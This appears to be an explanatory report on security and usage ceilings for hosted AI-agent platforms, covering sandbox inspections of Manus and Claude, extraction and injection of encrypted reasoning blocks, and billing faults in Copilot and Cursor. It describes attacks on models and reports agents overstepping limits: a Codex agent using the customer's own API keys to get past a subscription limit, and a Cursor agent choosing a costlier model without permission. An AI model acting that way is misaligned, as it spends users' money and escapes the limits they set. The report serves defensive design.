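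How well an approval step works depends on what the reviewer sees. Switchyard's server should generate the request from the actual action, with the real recipient, amount or account number, because instructions in the hostile invoice could determine what a model writes in a summary. The server should also request approval rarely, given Zenla and Huang's objection that agents act too often for anyone to review every step. For A, it could automatically approve draft entries that match a supplier's usual details and pause whenever the bank account changes. The bookkeeper should then call the supplier on a number she already had, since the one on the invoice may belong to the attacker.

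## What can a customer learn by inspecting the runtime, and when does it matter?

The *runtime* is the software environment in which an agent's code runs. The bookkeeper at Tenant A who asks her agent to total the invoices can also ask it to list every file in its sandbox. The agent is there to run commands for her, so it will usually run this one, and the reply can include anything Switchyard left there. An ordinary website sends its customers only pages, whereas an agent platform gives them the use of a computer on the provider's side, which they can inspect without exploiting a flaw.

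Some providers make it easy to inspect the runtime. Manus, a general-purpose agent from a Chinese start-up, let its first users open a code editor connected to the sandbox while the agent worked, according to heise online's *The Chinese AI agent Manus brings web search*.

### What inspections of Manus and Claude found

In March 2025, while Manus was still invitation-only, an X user called Jian asked it for its sandbox runtime code and received it. The code indicated that Manus used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model, 29 tools and Browser Use, an open-source program for operating a web browser, as The Decoder's *Chinese AI agent Manus uses Claude Sonnet and open-source technology* (2025) reported. The GitHub user jlia0 published the prompts, which describe an agent loop that takes one action at a time, a planner that supplies numbered steps, and a module that adds task-specific advice. They also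 include an instruction not to mention tool names to users.

Manus's chief scientist, Yichao Ji, confirmed the architecture. He said that the company had only lightly obfuscated the sandbox code (scrambled it to make it harder to read), and that the code only received commands from the agents. He also volunteered that Manus used modified Qwen models alongside Claude. E2B, which supplies Manus with sandboxes, later published a Manus co-founder's count of 27 tools and named Firecracker as the sandboxes' underlying technology. Since a supplier could use these details in its advertising, they can't have been very valuable as secrets.

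Ji also explained why some leaked prompts are false. The agent that talks to users has no access to the instructions of the planner or other components, so when someone tricks it into revealing them, its answer is usually made up. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models produced false but plausible system prompts when he used them through interfaces that had none. A file copied from the sandbox is much better evidence than a model's description of itself. If someone claims to have Switchyard's prompts, Switchyard should compare the text with the real ones before it responds.

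*Peeking Inside Claude Code on the Web's Sandbox* appeared a day after Anthropic released Claude Code on the web, a hosted version of its coding agent, in October 2025. Claude ran the inspection commands on request and summarised the results, without a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions). The results pointed to a container under gVisor, inside a virtual machine on Google's cloud. Outbound connections worked only through a web proxy that required a credential, and the container lacked several powerful administrator rights.

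The author concluded that the sandbox was strong and that a realistic escape would need a flaw in gVisor or in the program that managed the container's processes. Knowing this would help both an attacker and a customer choosing a vendor.

The most extensive copy came from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, in March 2026. *Security Disclosure* (Kloster, 2026) describes a session of about 20 minutes on a phone, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 packed up the sandbox's files and Kloster downloaded them through the ordinary export feature. He counts 915 files but doesn't itemise all of them. Most of those he lists are standard Linux configuration, which anyone can get by installing the same version of Linux. The password file contained only disabled passwords.

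The most sensitive item was an access token for the proxy that carried the sandbox's outbound traffic. It was valid for four hours, and its settings did not tie it to the container that received it. Kloster says he accessed no external systems, so he didn't show that the token worked elsewhere, but the design raises the same concern as Perplexity's portable token. The copy also contained network addresses. Several belonged to public services, such as Anthropic's API, and can be looked up by anyone. Others described the internal network, which could help an attacker who had already escaped the sandbox.

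Kloster recommends making the system folders read-only first and puts the token fourth. Switchyard should deal with the token before the folders. If Switchyard destroys every sandbox after one session, changes to system files disappear with it, and rights inside a gVisor container apply mainly to gVisor's own kernel. A token that works outside the sandbox remains useful after the sandbox is gone. Kloster's proposal to block downloads of system files would also achieve little, because the agent can print their contents in its replies.

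Claude refused three requests during the session, including one for a tool to test the firewall. Before the last refusal, it had already compiled a program, read out the access token and packaged the files. Kloster concludes that the refusals did not match the risk. This is an example of why Anthropic tells customers not to rely on model behaviour for security. Neither of the two write-ups on Claude's sandboxes records a reply from Anthropic.

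### Hidden reasoning that customers carried themselves

An agent platform can also give customers a model's reasoning in a form they cannot read. *Reasoning*, or chain of thought, is the long private text in which many models work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show at most a summary of it, partly to prevent *distillation*, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's output. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a small model trained on both answers and reconstructed reasoning scored 76.0 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 68.4 per cent for one trained on answers alone.

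The model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a task, but providers often don't store it between requests. They send it to the customer's program as an encrypted block, and the program returns the block with the next request. The encryption also detects tampering, so altering a block causes an error.

Green found in May 2026 that a block created in one session still worked in another, even in a different customer's account. In one test, a social security number that a model had reasoned about in the first account appeared in an answer in the second. He inferred that each provider probably used a single key for all customers' blocks. OpenAI told him it could not reproduce the result, and he sent his scripts too late. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might change its advice to developers. Green acknowledged that he had not recovered anything dramatic, but he advised both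 companies to fix the weakness before someone demonstrated harm.

Panfilov and colleagues demonstrated it in August. The strongest models resist requests to reveal their reasoning, but cheaper models from the same provider were more likely to comply. The researchers gave a strong model's encrypted reasoning block to a weaker model, which decrypted it as a normal part of its work, and got the weaker model to write out the contents. This worked with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In tests on 120 programming problems per model, they found that the recovered text had a median length equal to the number of reasoning tokens the provider billed, and 82 to 89 per cent of the texts were within 5 per cent of that number. Matching lengths can't prove that every word is right, but they make large omissions unlikely.

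The greater harm was to people who had published logs of their own agent sessions. The researchers collected 6,708 sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face and decoded 315,320 reasoning blocks. Private information appeared in 0.3 per cent of the blocks and 4.9 per cent of the sessions. Sessions from real users, rather than benchmark tests, contained 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 24 access tokens. These counts are approximate because an automated judge did the sorting.

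Of the 704 private items in the real users' reasoning, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. Some may have come from the model's memory, and others may have been left behind after a user cleaned the visible text. Asking the agent to remove secrets from a session often put them in the hidden reasoning, because the model listed them there first. The user then published a log that looked clean, with no way to check the hidden reasoning.

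Blocks could also carry instructions into a session. The researchers put a malicious instruction in a block and inserted that block into an unrelated session, where the model treated it as its own earlier thinking. When asked for a script to edit a presentation, the model wrote one that also uploaded the file to an outside server. Anyone who resumed a stranger's published session took this risk.

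All the providers acknowledged the researchers' report, and the attacks had stopped working by the time the paper appeared. The main fix made each block valid only in its own conversation and for the model that produced it. A tighter rule was evidently practical, because blocks from Claude Fable 5 had never worked with other Claude models.

The researchers propose attaching a value like this one to each block:

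*tag*(n+1) = H(user ‖ session ‖ H(*block*(n) ‖ *salt₂*) ‖ *salt₁*)

H is a hash function, ‖ joins values end to end, and the salts are extra values mixed in before hashing. If someone moves a block to another account or session, the provider calculates a different tag and rejects the block. Linking each block to the previous one also makes it harder to reuse a block out of order. But customers legitimately shorten long conversations, branch them and switch to cheaper models halfway through, so the provider has to preserve the chain through each of these changes.

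The tag doesn't stop a customer from replaying a whole conversation in its original order. The model that continues it has to read the reasoning, so the customer may still get it to repeat what it read. Panfilov and colleagues therefore call encrypted reasoning "semi-hidden" at best. Providers could store the reasoning on their own servers and give customers only a random reference, but this would require more storage and make the service more complex. Providers can deal with blocks that people have already published by retiring the old keys.

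Switchyard can't leave all of this to its model provider, because A and B both use Switchyard's account with the provider, and a tag that identifies the user doesn't distinguish them. Switchyard should keep the blocks in its own session logs, check which tenant owns the session before sending one, and never accept a block from a customer's browser. It should also remove the blocks from any trace that a customer exports or shares.

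### Which findings matter

| Class | What a customer may find | Examples | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | File layout, software versions, type of sandbox | Most of the Claude.ai copy; Claude Code on the web | Keep the software patched |
| Commercially sensitive | Prompts, tool lists, the way several agents divide the work, hidden reasoning | Manus; the reasoning blocks at three providers | Move it out of the sandbox if copying would hurt |
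| Dangerous | Working credentials, useful internal addresses, other customers' identifiers | The access token in the Claude.ai copy; the secrets in published reasoning | Remove it, and replace any exposed credential |

None of the published inspections of Manus or Claude's sandboxes reports finding another customer's files. Such a discovery would be the most serious result, because it would show that isolation had already failed.

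A finding's class can change with the rest of the system. Another customer's identifier is nearly harmless if the server checks ownership on every request, but Dify's missing checks made identifiers valuable. A version number becomes dangerous when someone publishes a flaw in that version. In January, Willison (2026) reported in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment* that ChatGPT's container could install packages through internal servers. That looked harmless until Check Point used one of those servers to pass data between accounts.

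### Should a provider rely on secrecy?

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out requirements for military ciphers. One was that a system should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands, so only the key should need to be secret. Engineers now apply *Kerckhoffs's principle* well beyond ciphers, because a design is hard to keep secret when many people have to know how it works, and because replacing a design is much harder than replacing a key.

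Kerckhoffs's principle applies especially well to hosted agents. Kerckhoffs worried that an enemy might capture the equipment, and Switchyard gives anyone who signs up access to its runtime. The runtime would have to stay secret from every customer, and for Claude Code on the web that secrecy lasted one day.

Kloster makes the best case for keeping the sandbox secret. An attacker with a copy of it can build a replica and prepare an escape where the provider can't monitor the work. Without a copy, the attacker has to experiment on the live service and may trigger an alarm. Secrecy therefore gives the defender more time, and perhaps a warning.

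That benefit is small on a platform with open registration. An attacker needs only one short session to collect the versions and settings, and gVisor and Firecracker are open source, so anyone can study most of the barrier without a copy of the sandbox. Secrecy can also do harm if engineers leave a credential in a file because they assume nobody will look. Patching quickly is a better way to gain that time, since a replica of last month's sandbox helps an attacker less if Switchyard has fixed the flaw they found in it.

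The rules Switchyard uses to detect suspicious accounts are still worth keeping secret. They sit outside the sandbox, where a customer can't read them directly, and Switchyard can change them if they leak. That makes them more like the key than the design in Kerckhoffs's principle, under which a system should stay secure even if everything except the key is public.

A provider should also assume that it can't take a disclosure back. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, the program customers run on their own computers. Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and had the code removed, but people had already copied it more than 40,000 times, according to *Inside Claude Code*. Anthropic said the leak exposed no customer data, so the main thing at risk was the code's commercial value.

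### Treat the sandbox image as published

The *image* is the stored copy of files from which a platform starts each sandbox. Switchyard should build it as if its contents would be published, and do the same for everything it adds when a session starts. Manus came close to doing this openly in January 2026. It told users that they could take full administrator control of their sandbox, alter system files or erase the disk, and that none of this would affect other sandboxes or give access to account data. A provider can make that offer only if its security doesn't depend on how customers behave inside the sandbox.

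The same statement lists access tokens among a sandbox's contents, including ones that Manus assigns to users. This is compatible with the rule if the tokens are narrow in scope, short-lived and bound to the session, but Switchyard's proxy is safer because it keeps tokens out of the sandbox.

People other than the customer may be able to read the sandbox's contents. Manus warns that anyone invited to collaborate on a task can read and change files in its sandbox by instructing the agent, and it switches off connectors when collaboration starts. The author of a hostile invoice may also be able to read and change files this way, so a credential in A's sandbox is a danger to A even if everyone at the firm is honest.

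The provider's own code is best kept outside the sandbox. In what Willison calls the external sandbox pattern, the agent loop runs elsewhere, and only the code it sends for execution goes into the sandbox. Anthropic gets the same effect by separating the loop from the container. If Switchyard's loop and prompts are never in the sandbox, a customer who copies every file there won't get them, although the model may still output parts of its prompt.

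AWS documents a version of this for customers who run Anthropic's agent sessions in their own microVMs. The organisation's main Anthropic key never reaches the microVM, but code running there can read a second, narrower key for the environment. Under the publication rule, the customer should assume a hostile program will read that second key and should limit what the key can do.

Prompts reach the model even if they never reach the sandbox, so they too should contain nothing that would do harm if published. Green showed that the length of a model's reasoning, or the time it takes, can reveal a secret in the instructions even when the model never states it, so encrypting the reasoning isn't enough to protect such a secret.

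Switchyard can check all this by doing what the inspectors did. Before each release, an automated test should start a real session, collect every readable file, setting and log, and search them for credentials, internal addresses and other tenants' names. The test has to run in a live sandbox because the platform may add credentials only when a session starts, and a scan of the stored image would miss those.

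### What terms of service and safe harbours allow

Most software contracts restrict this kind of research. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid reverse engineering except where the law protects it. It is less clear whether asking an agent to list its own files counts, since the customer is using the product as intended. Copying the whole runtime to examine it offline is more likely to count. A provider can close a researcher's account for breaching the terms without going to court.

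A *safe harbour* is a provider's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its disclosure rules. These rules typically require researchers to use their own accounts, avoid other people's data, report what they find and allow time for a fix. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research. That policy doesn't prevent a company from suing, and Switchyard's promise would not bind the vendor that rents it sandboxes. Switchyard should therefore state which systems its safe harbour covers.

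The two reasoning studies show how uneven the treatment can be. Green reported through the companies' reward programmes and took their replies as permission to publish. During his tests, OpenAI's coding agent stopped until he had sent photographs of his driving licence to a programme for approved security researchers. Both companies' agents later refused to help him extract confidential text, so he switched to a Chinese model that did not refuse. An attacker could also switch models, so these refusals mainly slow down people who intend to report what they find.

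Panfilov and colleagues had a harder problem, because they could measure the harm to users only by decoding strangers' reasoning. They worked in an isolated system, deleted the secrets after counting them, and informed the providers, Microsoft and Hugging Face before publication. A safe harbour that bars all contact with other people's data might not have covered them, even though the logs were already public. Kloster deleted his copy and recorded the deletion, but he published the internal addresses and identifiers in full in his write-up. Switchyard should ask researchers in its policy to leave out such details, since readers can understand the flaw without them.

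## How do usage ceilings work, and why do they fail?

Usage ceilings are supposed to stop customers from getting more agent work than they pay for. A customer who gets a hundred hours of work for the price of one costs Switchyard real money in model fees, while one who copies every file in its sandbox costs it almost nothing. Each ceiling counts some measure of use and blocks further use above a set number. Most failures come from counting the wrong thing or counting it too late.

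### How a rate limit handles bursts

Many rate limits follow a rule called the *token bucket*. The tokens here are permits to make a request, not access tokens or model tokens. Each account has a bucket that holds a limited number of permits. Every request uses one, and the platform adds new ones at a fixed rate until the bucket is full. When the bucket is empty, requests wait or fail.

The rule has two settings, the capacity *C* and the refill rate *r*. If the bucket held *p* permits after the last request, then *t* seconds later it holds

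min(*C*, *p* + *r* × *t*)

The platform therefore has to store only *p* and the time of the last request for each account.

Suppose Switchyard sets the capacity at 20 permits and the refill rate at 2 per second. Tenant A's agent has been idle, so its bucket is full when it sends 30 requests at once. Twenty succeed and ten fail. If the agent then sends two requests a second, they all succeed, because the bucket gains permits as fast as the agent uses them. If it sends five a second, about three in every five fail. After ten seconds without requests, the bucket is full again and the agent can send another burst of 20.

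In any period of *T* seconds, the account can make at most *C* + *r* × *T* requests, which is 140 in a minute and 7,220 in an hour. The capacity *C* noticeably raises the limit over a minute but barely changes it over an hour, so Switchyard can allow generous bursts without adding much to the hourly total.

A simpler rule would allow 120 requests per calendar minute. The long-run average is the same, but the count resets all at once, so an account could make 120 requests in the last second of one minute and 120 in the first second of the next. That is 240 requests in two seconds, compared with the 24 the bucket would allow.

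The rule is easy to apply on one machine. But if Switchyard has ten gateway machines and each keeps its own buckets, an account whose requests reach all ten can send 200 in a burst, so the machines need a shared count. The bucket should also belong to the paying account. If each API key had its own bucket, a customer who could create keys freely could raise the limit by making more.

### Rate, concurrency, credit and spending

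Platforms combine several usage ceilings because a rate limit doesn't restrict how much work each request triggers. One request can start an agent that runs for eight hours.

| Ceiling | What it limits | Example on Switchyard | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | Requests in a given time | 2 a second, with bursts of 20 | One request that starts hours of work |
| Concurrency | Tasks running at the same moment | 5 tasks | One costly task after another |
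| Credit | Use that the customer has paid for or received free | 1,000 credits a month | Work that the meter records late or not at all |
| Spending | What the customer can owe beyond those credits | $200 a month | Costs that the meter leaves out, such as an outside search service |

The average number of running tasks equals the rate at which tasks start multiplied by how long they last. An account that starts only six tasks an hour would never reach Switchyard's rate limit, but if each task lasts two hours, 12 will be running at once. The concurrency limit of five prevents this.

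GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, uses several of these ceilings for Copilot, its AI coding assistant. In April 2026, *Enforcing new limits and retiring Opus 4.6 Fast from Copilot Pro+* (2026) announced limits that protect the whole service and others that protect the capacity of particular models. A customer who reaches a service limit has to wait for the session to reset, but one who reaches a model's limit can switch to another model. GitHub also asked customers not to send requests in "large, concentrated waves", which a token bucket with a small capacity would prevent.

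An alert does not limit usage. According to GitHub's *Overview of request-based billing (legacy)*, customers on Copilot's older billing can set a budget and receive alerts at 75, 90 and 100 per cent of it. An agent that works overnight can pass all three thresholds before anyone reads the first alert.

### Why nobody knows what a task will cost

To enforce a credit limit, Switchyard has to decide whether a customer can afford a task before the task starts. That is difficult because the cost depends on how many steps the agent takes, which Switchyard can't know until the agent has done the work.

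The cost also grows faster than the number of steps. A model doesn't remember earlier calls, so the agent loop sends it the whole conversation each time. Suppose the first call contains 10,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each step adds 2,000 more. A task with *n* steps then needs this many input tokens:

10,000 × *n* + 1,000 × *n* × (*n* − 1)

A ten-step task needs 190,000 input tokens, and a forty-step task needs 1,960,000. At Claude Haiku 4.5's price of $1 per million input tokens, the input costs $0.19 for the short task and $1.96 for the long one, so four times as many steps cost about ten times as much. Prompt caching reduces the price of the repeated text, but the amount of repeated text billed still grows with every step.

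The choice of model matters even more. According to Jacobs, in *GitHub just switched Copilot to metered billing*, a million output tokens in Copilot cost about $1.25 on OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 nano and about $30 on its GPT-5.5, or 24 times as much. Jacobs also reports that Copilot customers used about 94 credits, worth one cent each, on a request to build a Minesweeper game and 5,000 credits on "a couple of" saved code changes.

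### Reserve, run, settle

Hotels have a similar problem, and they solve it by blocking an amount on the guest's card at check-in and charging the real bill at check-out. Switchyard can do the same with credits:

1. **Reserve.** Before a task starts, Switchyard moves 5 credits from the customer's available balance into a hold. If fewer than 5 are available, the task doesn't start.
2. **Run.** The agent spends from the hold. If the hold can't cover the next model call, Switchyard tries to reserve more, and pauses the task if the balance is too low.
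3. **Settle.** When the task ends, Switchyard charges what the task used and returns the rest.

If A has 10 credits and the task turns out to cost 3.2, the account goes through these states:

| Moment | Available | Held | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the task | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the reservation | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| After settlement | 6.8 | 0 | 3.2 |

Each row adds up to 10, which gives Switchyard an easy test for accounting mistakes.

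This works because a single model call is much easier to price than a whole task. The gateway can count the input and cap the output length. On Claude Haiku 4.5, a call with 50,000 input tokens and a cap of 8,000 output tokens costs at most $0.05 + $0.04 = $0.09. If the model stops after 1,000 output tokens, the call costs $0.055, and the remaining $0.035 stays in the hold.

Pausing a task is better than ending it, because the customer has already paid for the work done. Switchyard keeps the session's log outside the loop, so the agent can continue once the customer adds credits.

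If a loop process crashes, the task is not settled and the customer's credits stay on hold. Holds therefore need an expiry time, but Switchyard must confirm that the task has stopped before releasing its hold. Otherwise, a task that is still running becomes free. A settlement message may arrive twice after a network fault, so each message needs a unique number that lets the meter ignore repeats. A customer who cancels a task should pay for the calls already made. If Switchyard charged only for finished tasks, any task that stopped just before the end would be free.

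### Eight tasks on ten credits

A reservation protects an account's balance only if checking and reducing it happen in a single step. Suppose an account with 10 credits starts eight tasks at the same instant, and each task will use 5. If Switchyard checks the balance first and charges later, all eight checks find 10 credits, more than the 5 each task needs, so all eight tasks start. They use 40 credits, and the balance ends at −30. Engineers call this a *race condition* because the result depends on the timing of overlapping steps.

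An *atomic* operation is one that no other operation can interrupt. With an atomic reservation, one task takes 5 credits and leaves 5, and another takes those and leaves none. The other six find an empty balance, and Switchyard refuses them. The customer gets two tasks for 10 credits. In PostgreSQL, a single statement can do this:

```
UPDATE accounts
SET available = available - 5
WHERE id = 'A' AND available >= 5;
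```

When several tasks run this statement at once, the database makes them wait for one another and rechecks the condition against the current balance. The statement changes a row for two of the tasks and no rows for the other six, so Switchyard refuses those six.

Honest customers can cause this too. Many agents hand parts of a job to *subagents*, further agents that work on their own piece and report back, and these often start together. A dishonest customer would start more of them. A concurrency limit reduces the loss, but with a limit of three tasks, the account in the example could still use 15 credits and overrun by 5. The service therefore needs the atomic reservation as well.

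A reservation that is too small can let an account exceed its limit. If Switchyard held 1 credit for each task and never checked again, the account could start ten tasks and use 50 credits.

Slow metering has much the same effect as a race condition, but over hours. Some meters total charges well after the usage occurs, as Perplexity's did. If a meter reports each charge six hours late and an account can spend $20 an hour, the account can go $120 past its cap before the platform reacts.

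### Copilot: charging for the prompt, not the work

GitHub began enforcing a monthly allowance of "premium requests" for paying Copilot customers on 18 June 2025 (GitHub, 2025). Each customer prompt counted as one request times the model's multiplier, so a prompt to an advanced model could use 5 or 20 requests. Models included in the plan had a multiplier of 0, so customers could use them without limit.

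GitHub counted only the prompts that customers sent, so the agent could call tools and work through a task at no further charge. A session with Copilot's cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's servers, used one request however long it lasted. Counting prompts made sense for a chat assistant that gave one answer to each question. But by early 2026 a prompt could start hours of work, and some customers, without breaking any rule, openly planned their work to get as much as possible from each prompt.

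In February 2026, a user reported a more serious fault as issue 292452 in the public bug list for Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor. Gallagher's *How VS Code Copilot Chat Premium Features Leak into Subagents* explains that Copilot charged for the model the customer had chosen at the start, even when a subagent ran on a more expensive one. The multiplier for an included model was 0, so if the customer had started with one, the subagent's work was free.

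The user had first reported this privately to Microsoft's security team. According to the user, the team replied that bypassing billing was outside its scope and repeatedly told them to file a public bug report. Microsoft had a point, since the fault exposed nobody's data, but the result was a public page with instructions for using expensive models for free. Switchyard should accept reports of metering faults privately, whichever team then handles them.

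Gallagher argues that such a fault threatens more than revenue, because a platform may have other rules that depend on which model is used. For example, if A's administrator forbids a particular model but Switchyard checks only the model that starts the conversation, a subagent could still use the forbidden one.

The fault may not have affected many customers. The report concerned the Insiders version of VS Code, in which Microsoft tests new features. A developer who tried the same setup in the ordinary version found that the subagent ran on the cheap model despite the request for a more expensive one.

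### The fix, and the change of billing

Microsoft appears to have fixed this separately, well before GitHub changed its prices. The Visual Studio Code Insiders build of 9 February 2026 limited subagents to models with a multiplier no higher than the main agent's. The release notes for the next stable version, *February 2026 (version 1.110)* (2026), don't mention the limit, but the editor's current documentation does. If a subagent requests a model above the main model's cost tier, the customer gets an error message that suggests alternatives. The documentation describes this check only for the editor's older agent program, which Microsoft plans to remove in February 2027.

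The limit stopped customers from getting a costly model at a cheap model's rate, but one prompt still covered any amount of work. GitHub replaced that rule in a billing change announced in late April. From 1 June, it charged for input, output and cached tokens at each model's published price (GitHub, 2026). The charges came out of a monthly allowance of AI Credits, each worth $0.01 according to GitHub's *How model pricing works*.

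GitHub's reason for the change was commercial. A quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost a customer the same, and GitHub had been absorbing much of the extra cost of the longer sessions. The announcement doesn't mention the February report, and GitHub's reason would have applied without that report. GitHub had already paused new sign-ups for several plans, which showed the strain. In late August, GitHub (2026) announced that it would reopen sign-ups for the Business and Enterprise plans.

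Subscription prices stayed the same. The $10 Copilot Pro plan was to include $10 of credits, although Jacobs lists $15 after the change took effect. GitHub also stopped letting customers who used up their allowance continue on a cheaper model.

Many customers objected. Tech Times' *GitHub Copilot Billing Switches to Token Costs Today* (2026) reported more than 400 comments and nearly 900 downvotes on GitHub's discussion page, and relayed accounts of developers who expected their monthly bills to rise from $29 to $750, or from $50 to $3,000. GitHub had warned that heavy users of agents would probably pay more, according to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the GitHub Copilot pricing changes*.

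After the change, one customer reported spending 840 credits on a cautious first day, and another used 21 per cent of a month's allowance in a day. A third, the developer Henri Kinnunen, used 161 credits in a productive day by asking for small, specific changes. These customers chose to post about their experiences, so their reports don't show what a typical customer pays, but they do show how hard spending was to predict. Charging by model token ties the price to the cost of providing the service, but it also moves the uncertainty from GitHub to its customers, many of whom had chosen Copilot for its predictable price.

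Customers with annual plans kept the old billing until their plans expired, but with higher multipliers. The multiplier for GPT-5.4 rose from 1 to 6, according to Neowin's *It's official* (2026). That raises GitHub's income per prompt, but GitHub still charges these customers the same for a short question as for a prompt that starts an afternoon's work.

### Building a meter that counts the work

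Gallagher proposes testing any platform of this kind by asking whether a request that the platform records as cheap can cause expensive work without a matching charge. On Switchyard, the answer depends mainly on where the meter is. It belongs at the model gateway, since every model call has to pass through the gateway. For each call, the gateway should check that the account may use the model, reserve the maximum cost, make the call and charge for the model that actually ran. The customer's browser or editor can display an estimate, but the gateway should never accept a price or a model's cost tier from either.

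The gateway also has to identify which customer to charge. When A's agent starts a subagent, the subagent should receive a signed credential that names A and the budget of the original task. The subagent can't alter the credential, and any further subagents inherit it, so all of them spend from one hold. If each subagent got a new budget, an agent could multiply its allowance by delegating. A subagent's settings, including its choice of model, may come from a file that the customer or a stranger wrote, so the gateway should treat them as a request, not as permission.

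A *ledger* is a list of charges and payments that the platform adds to but never rewrites. If Switchyard overcharges A, it adds a refund and leaves the original entry in place. Each entry should record the account, the task, the agent and its parent, the model requested, the model that ran, the tokens used, the price and the reservation. Running time, web searches and other paid services need entries too. The balance is the sum of the entries, so Switchyard can always explain it.

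The ledger can also reveal faults that no test anticipated. Suppose the model provider bills Switchyard $5,000 for a week and the ledger accounts for $4,400. Some path to the model then costs $600 a week without being charged to any customer. Comparing the totals for each model would narrow the search. This comparison could have exposed the Copilot fault without a user report, because the provider's records would have shown more use of the expensive models than customers were charged for.

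Finally, Switchyard should cap *unsettled use*, which is usage that an account has not yet paid for. It can keep this small by settling after every model call instead of at the end of the task. When a charge arrives late, as with some outside services, Switchyard can estimate it and hold that amount. The cap should be lowest for new accounts, since one person may have opened many of them, and can be higher for customers with years of paid invoices.

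### When the bill runs away from an honest customer

The same faults can also cost customers money. Cursor, which sells a code editor with AI agents, has had several complaints of this kind. In *Cursor-agent silently falls back to session model*, a user reports setting subagents to use cheaper models, under names that Cursor's program didn't recognise. Instead of giving an error, the program ran about 32 subagents on the session's main model, GPT-5.4, at a cost of about $1,637 in 90 minutes. A platform should reject a request for a model it doesn't recognise, because a cheaper substitute may do the task badly and a more expensive one may produce a bill the customer didn't agree to.

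A customer may also not know which model is running. In *Subagents are using Expensive Opus 4.78Max Fast*, a user had selected a model called Composer 2.5 Fast, but the subagents ran on a more expensive Opus model. The user quotes the main agent's explanation that it had picked Opus for a more thorough review without the user's permission. In *Subagent Pricing Incorrect*, Noxide reported that the dashboard listed a cheap subagent's work under the main model's name. Cursor replied that the amounts were right and only the name was wrong. A customer can't verify that from a dashboard with wrong names, so the bill should show the model that ran, taken directly from the ledger.

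An agent can also get past a usage ceiling by spending its user's money elsewhere. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, an OpenAI customer describes splitting a large image and video analysis job among ten sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in July 2026. When one session reached its subscription limit, the agent wrote a program that continued the job with the customer's own API keys, which were in a file it could read. The calls cost $453 in one day across two vendors. Codex's log didn't show them because separate programs had made them, and the customer found them on a billing page.

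The subscription limit worked correctly in that case. The agent had instructions to continue until the job was done, and it had the means to do so. Telling agents to stop and ask at a limit would help, but restricting access to the keys would help more. On Switchyard, the keys would be in the vault, and the proxy would refuse any session without permission to use them. Customers should also set a spending cap at each vendor, because Switchyard's own ceilings don't cover keys that a customer uses elsewhere.

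Limits on the number of subagents help less than they seem to. By default, the older agent program in VS Code doesn't let subagents start their own subagents. If the customer turns this on, it allows five levels. If every agent started four others, five levels would contain 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,364 subagents. A single budget for the whole task, with a limit on its running time, controls the cost directly. VS Code can display the credits each subagent uses, but the setting is off by default. Switchyard should show a running total of credits to everyone.

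The customer should decide what happens when the budget runs out. In *Agent launches expensive Task subagents / high-tier models without explicit user consent*, a Cursor user describes having to interrupt one of the subagents and then undo the work. A spending limit that paused the task could have stopped it sooner. GitHub lets organisations choose between a firm cap and extra use at published prices. Switchyard should make the cap the default, because resuming a paused task is easier than reversing a large bill. A hospital's overnight agent may need to keep running past the cap, but its administrator should choose that deliberately.

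Customers who share a balance also need individual limits. Copilot's Business plan pools 1,900 credits per user each month across an organisation, so a team of ten shares 19,000. One task of 5,000 credits would use more than a quarter of the team's monthly total. GitHub therefore lets administrators set budgets for individual users as well as for the organisation.

An attacker can also use a cap to shut down a firm's agents. If a hostile invoice got A's agent to repeat an expensive task, a single cap for the whole firm would limit the bill but stop all of the firm's agents once it was reached. If the invoice agent had its own small budget, only invoice processing would stop.

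## How do people get more than one account's worth of use?

A usage limit on each account does little to stop a person who opens fifty accounts, shares one with friends or runs work on somebody else's. In all these cases, Switchyard's meter can count every model token correctly and still not show how much each person used, because it tracks usage by account.

### What an extra account is worth

Suppose Switchyard gives each new account ten free half-hour sessions. At the earlier price of $0.54 a session, the allowance is worth $5.40. If another account takes only an email address and a minute of someone's time, worth perhaps $0.10, each extra account leaves its owner $5.30 ahead. Someone who opens *n* extra accounts gains

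*n* × (*v* − *c*)

where *v* is the value of the allowance and *c* is the cost of getting one more account. Fifty accounts bring in $265. As long as *v* is larger than *c*, a ceiling on each account puts no limit on the total.

Switchyard can raise *c* or lower *v*. It could also release the allowance in steps, giving $1 at sign-up and the other $4.40 after a payment check that would cost an abuser $6 to pass again. An extra account would then yield at most $0.90, and an abuser who went through the check would lose money.

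The value of an allowance also depends on who holds it. *Free tokens for sale*, by the sign-in software company Okta, describes a service called Poison Claude that resells access to Anthropic's models. Its website says it pools accounts with free credits, such as the $100 Amazon gives new cloud customers, and charges 5 to 15 per cent of the official price. A $100 credit therefore brings the reseller only $5 to $15, so an account that costs more than $15 to open loses money. A developer who wants the credit for his own work may value it at nearly $100, but he won't open thousands of accounts. Even a modest hurdle at sign-up should therefore deter resellers most.

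### Repeated free trials

Most figures on trial abuse come from the payment company Stripe, which sees a large share of sign-ups and also sells a filter against abusive ones. *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse* (Lin and Wang, March 2026) reports that Stripe's detection of abusive trials rose 6.2-fold between November and February. Over two months, the filter blocked more than 550,000 trials at four AI companies and saved them an estimated $4.4 million, or about $8 a trial. Start-ups with free trials, self-service sign-up and direct access to a model faced ten times as many attempts as companies selling AI to large organisations.

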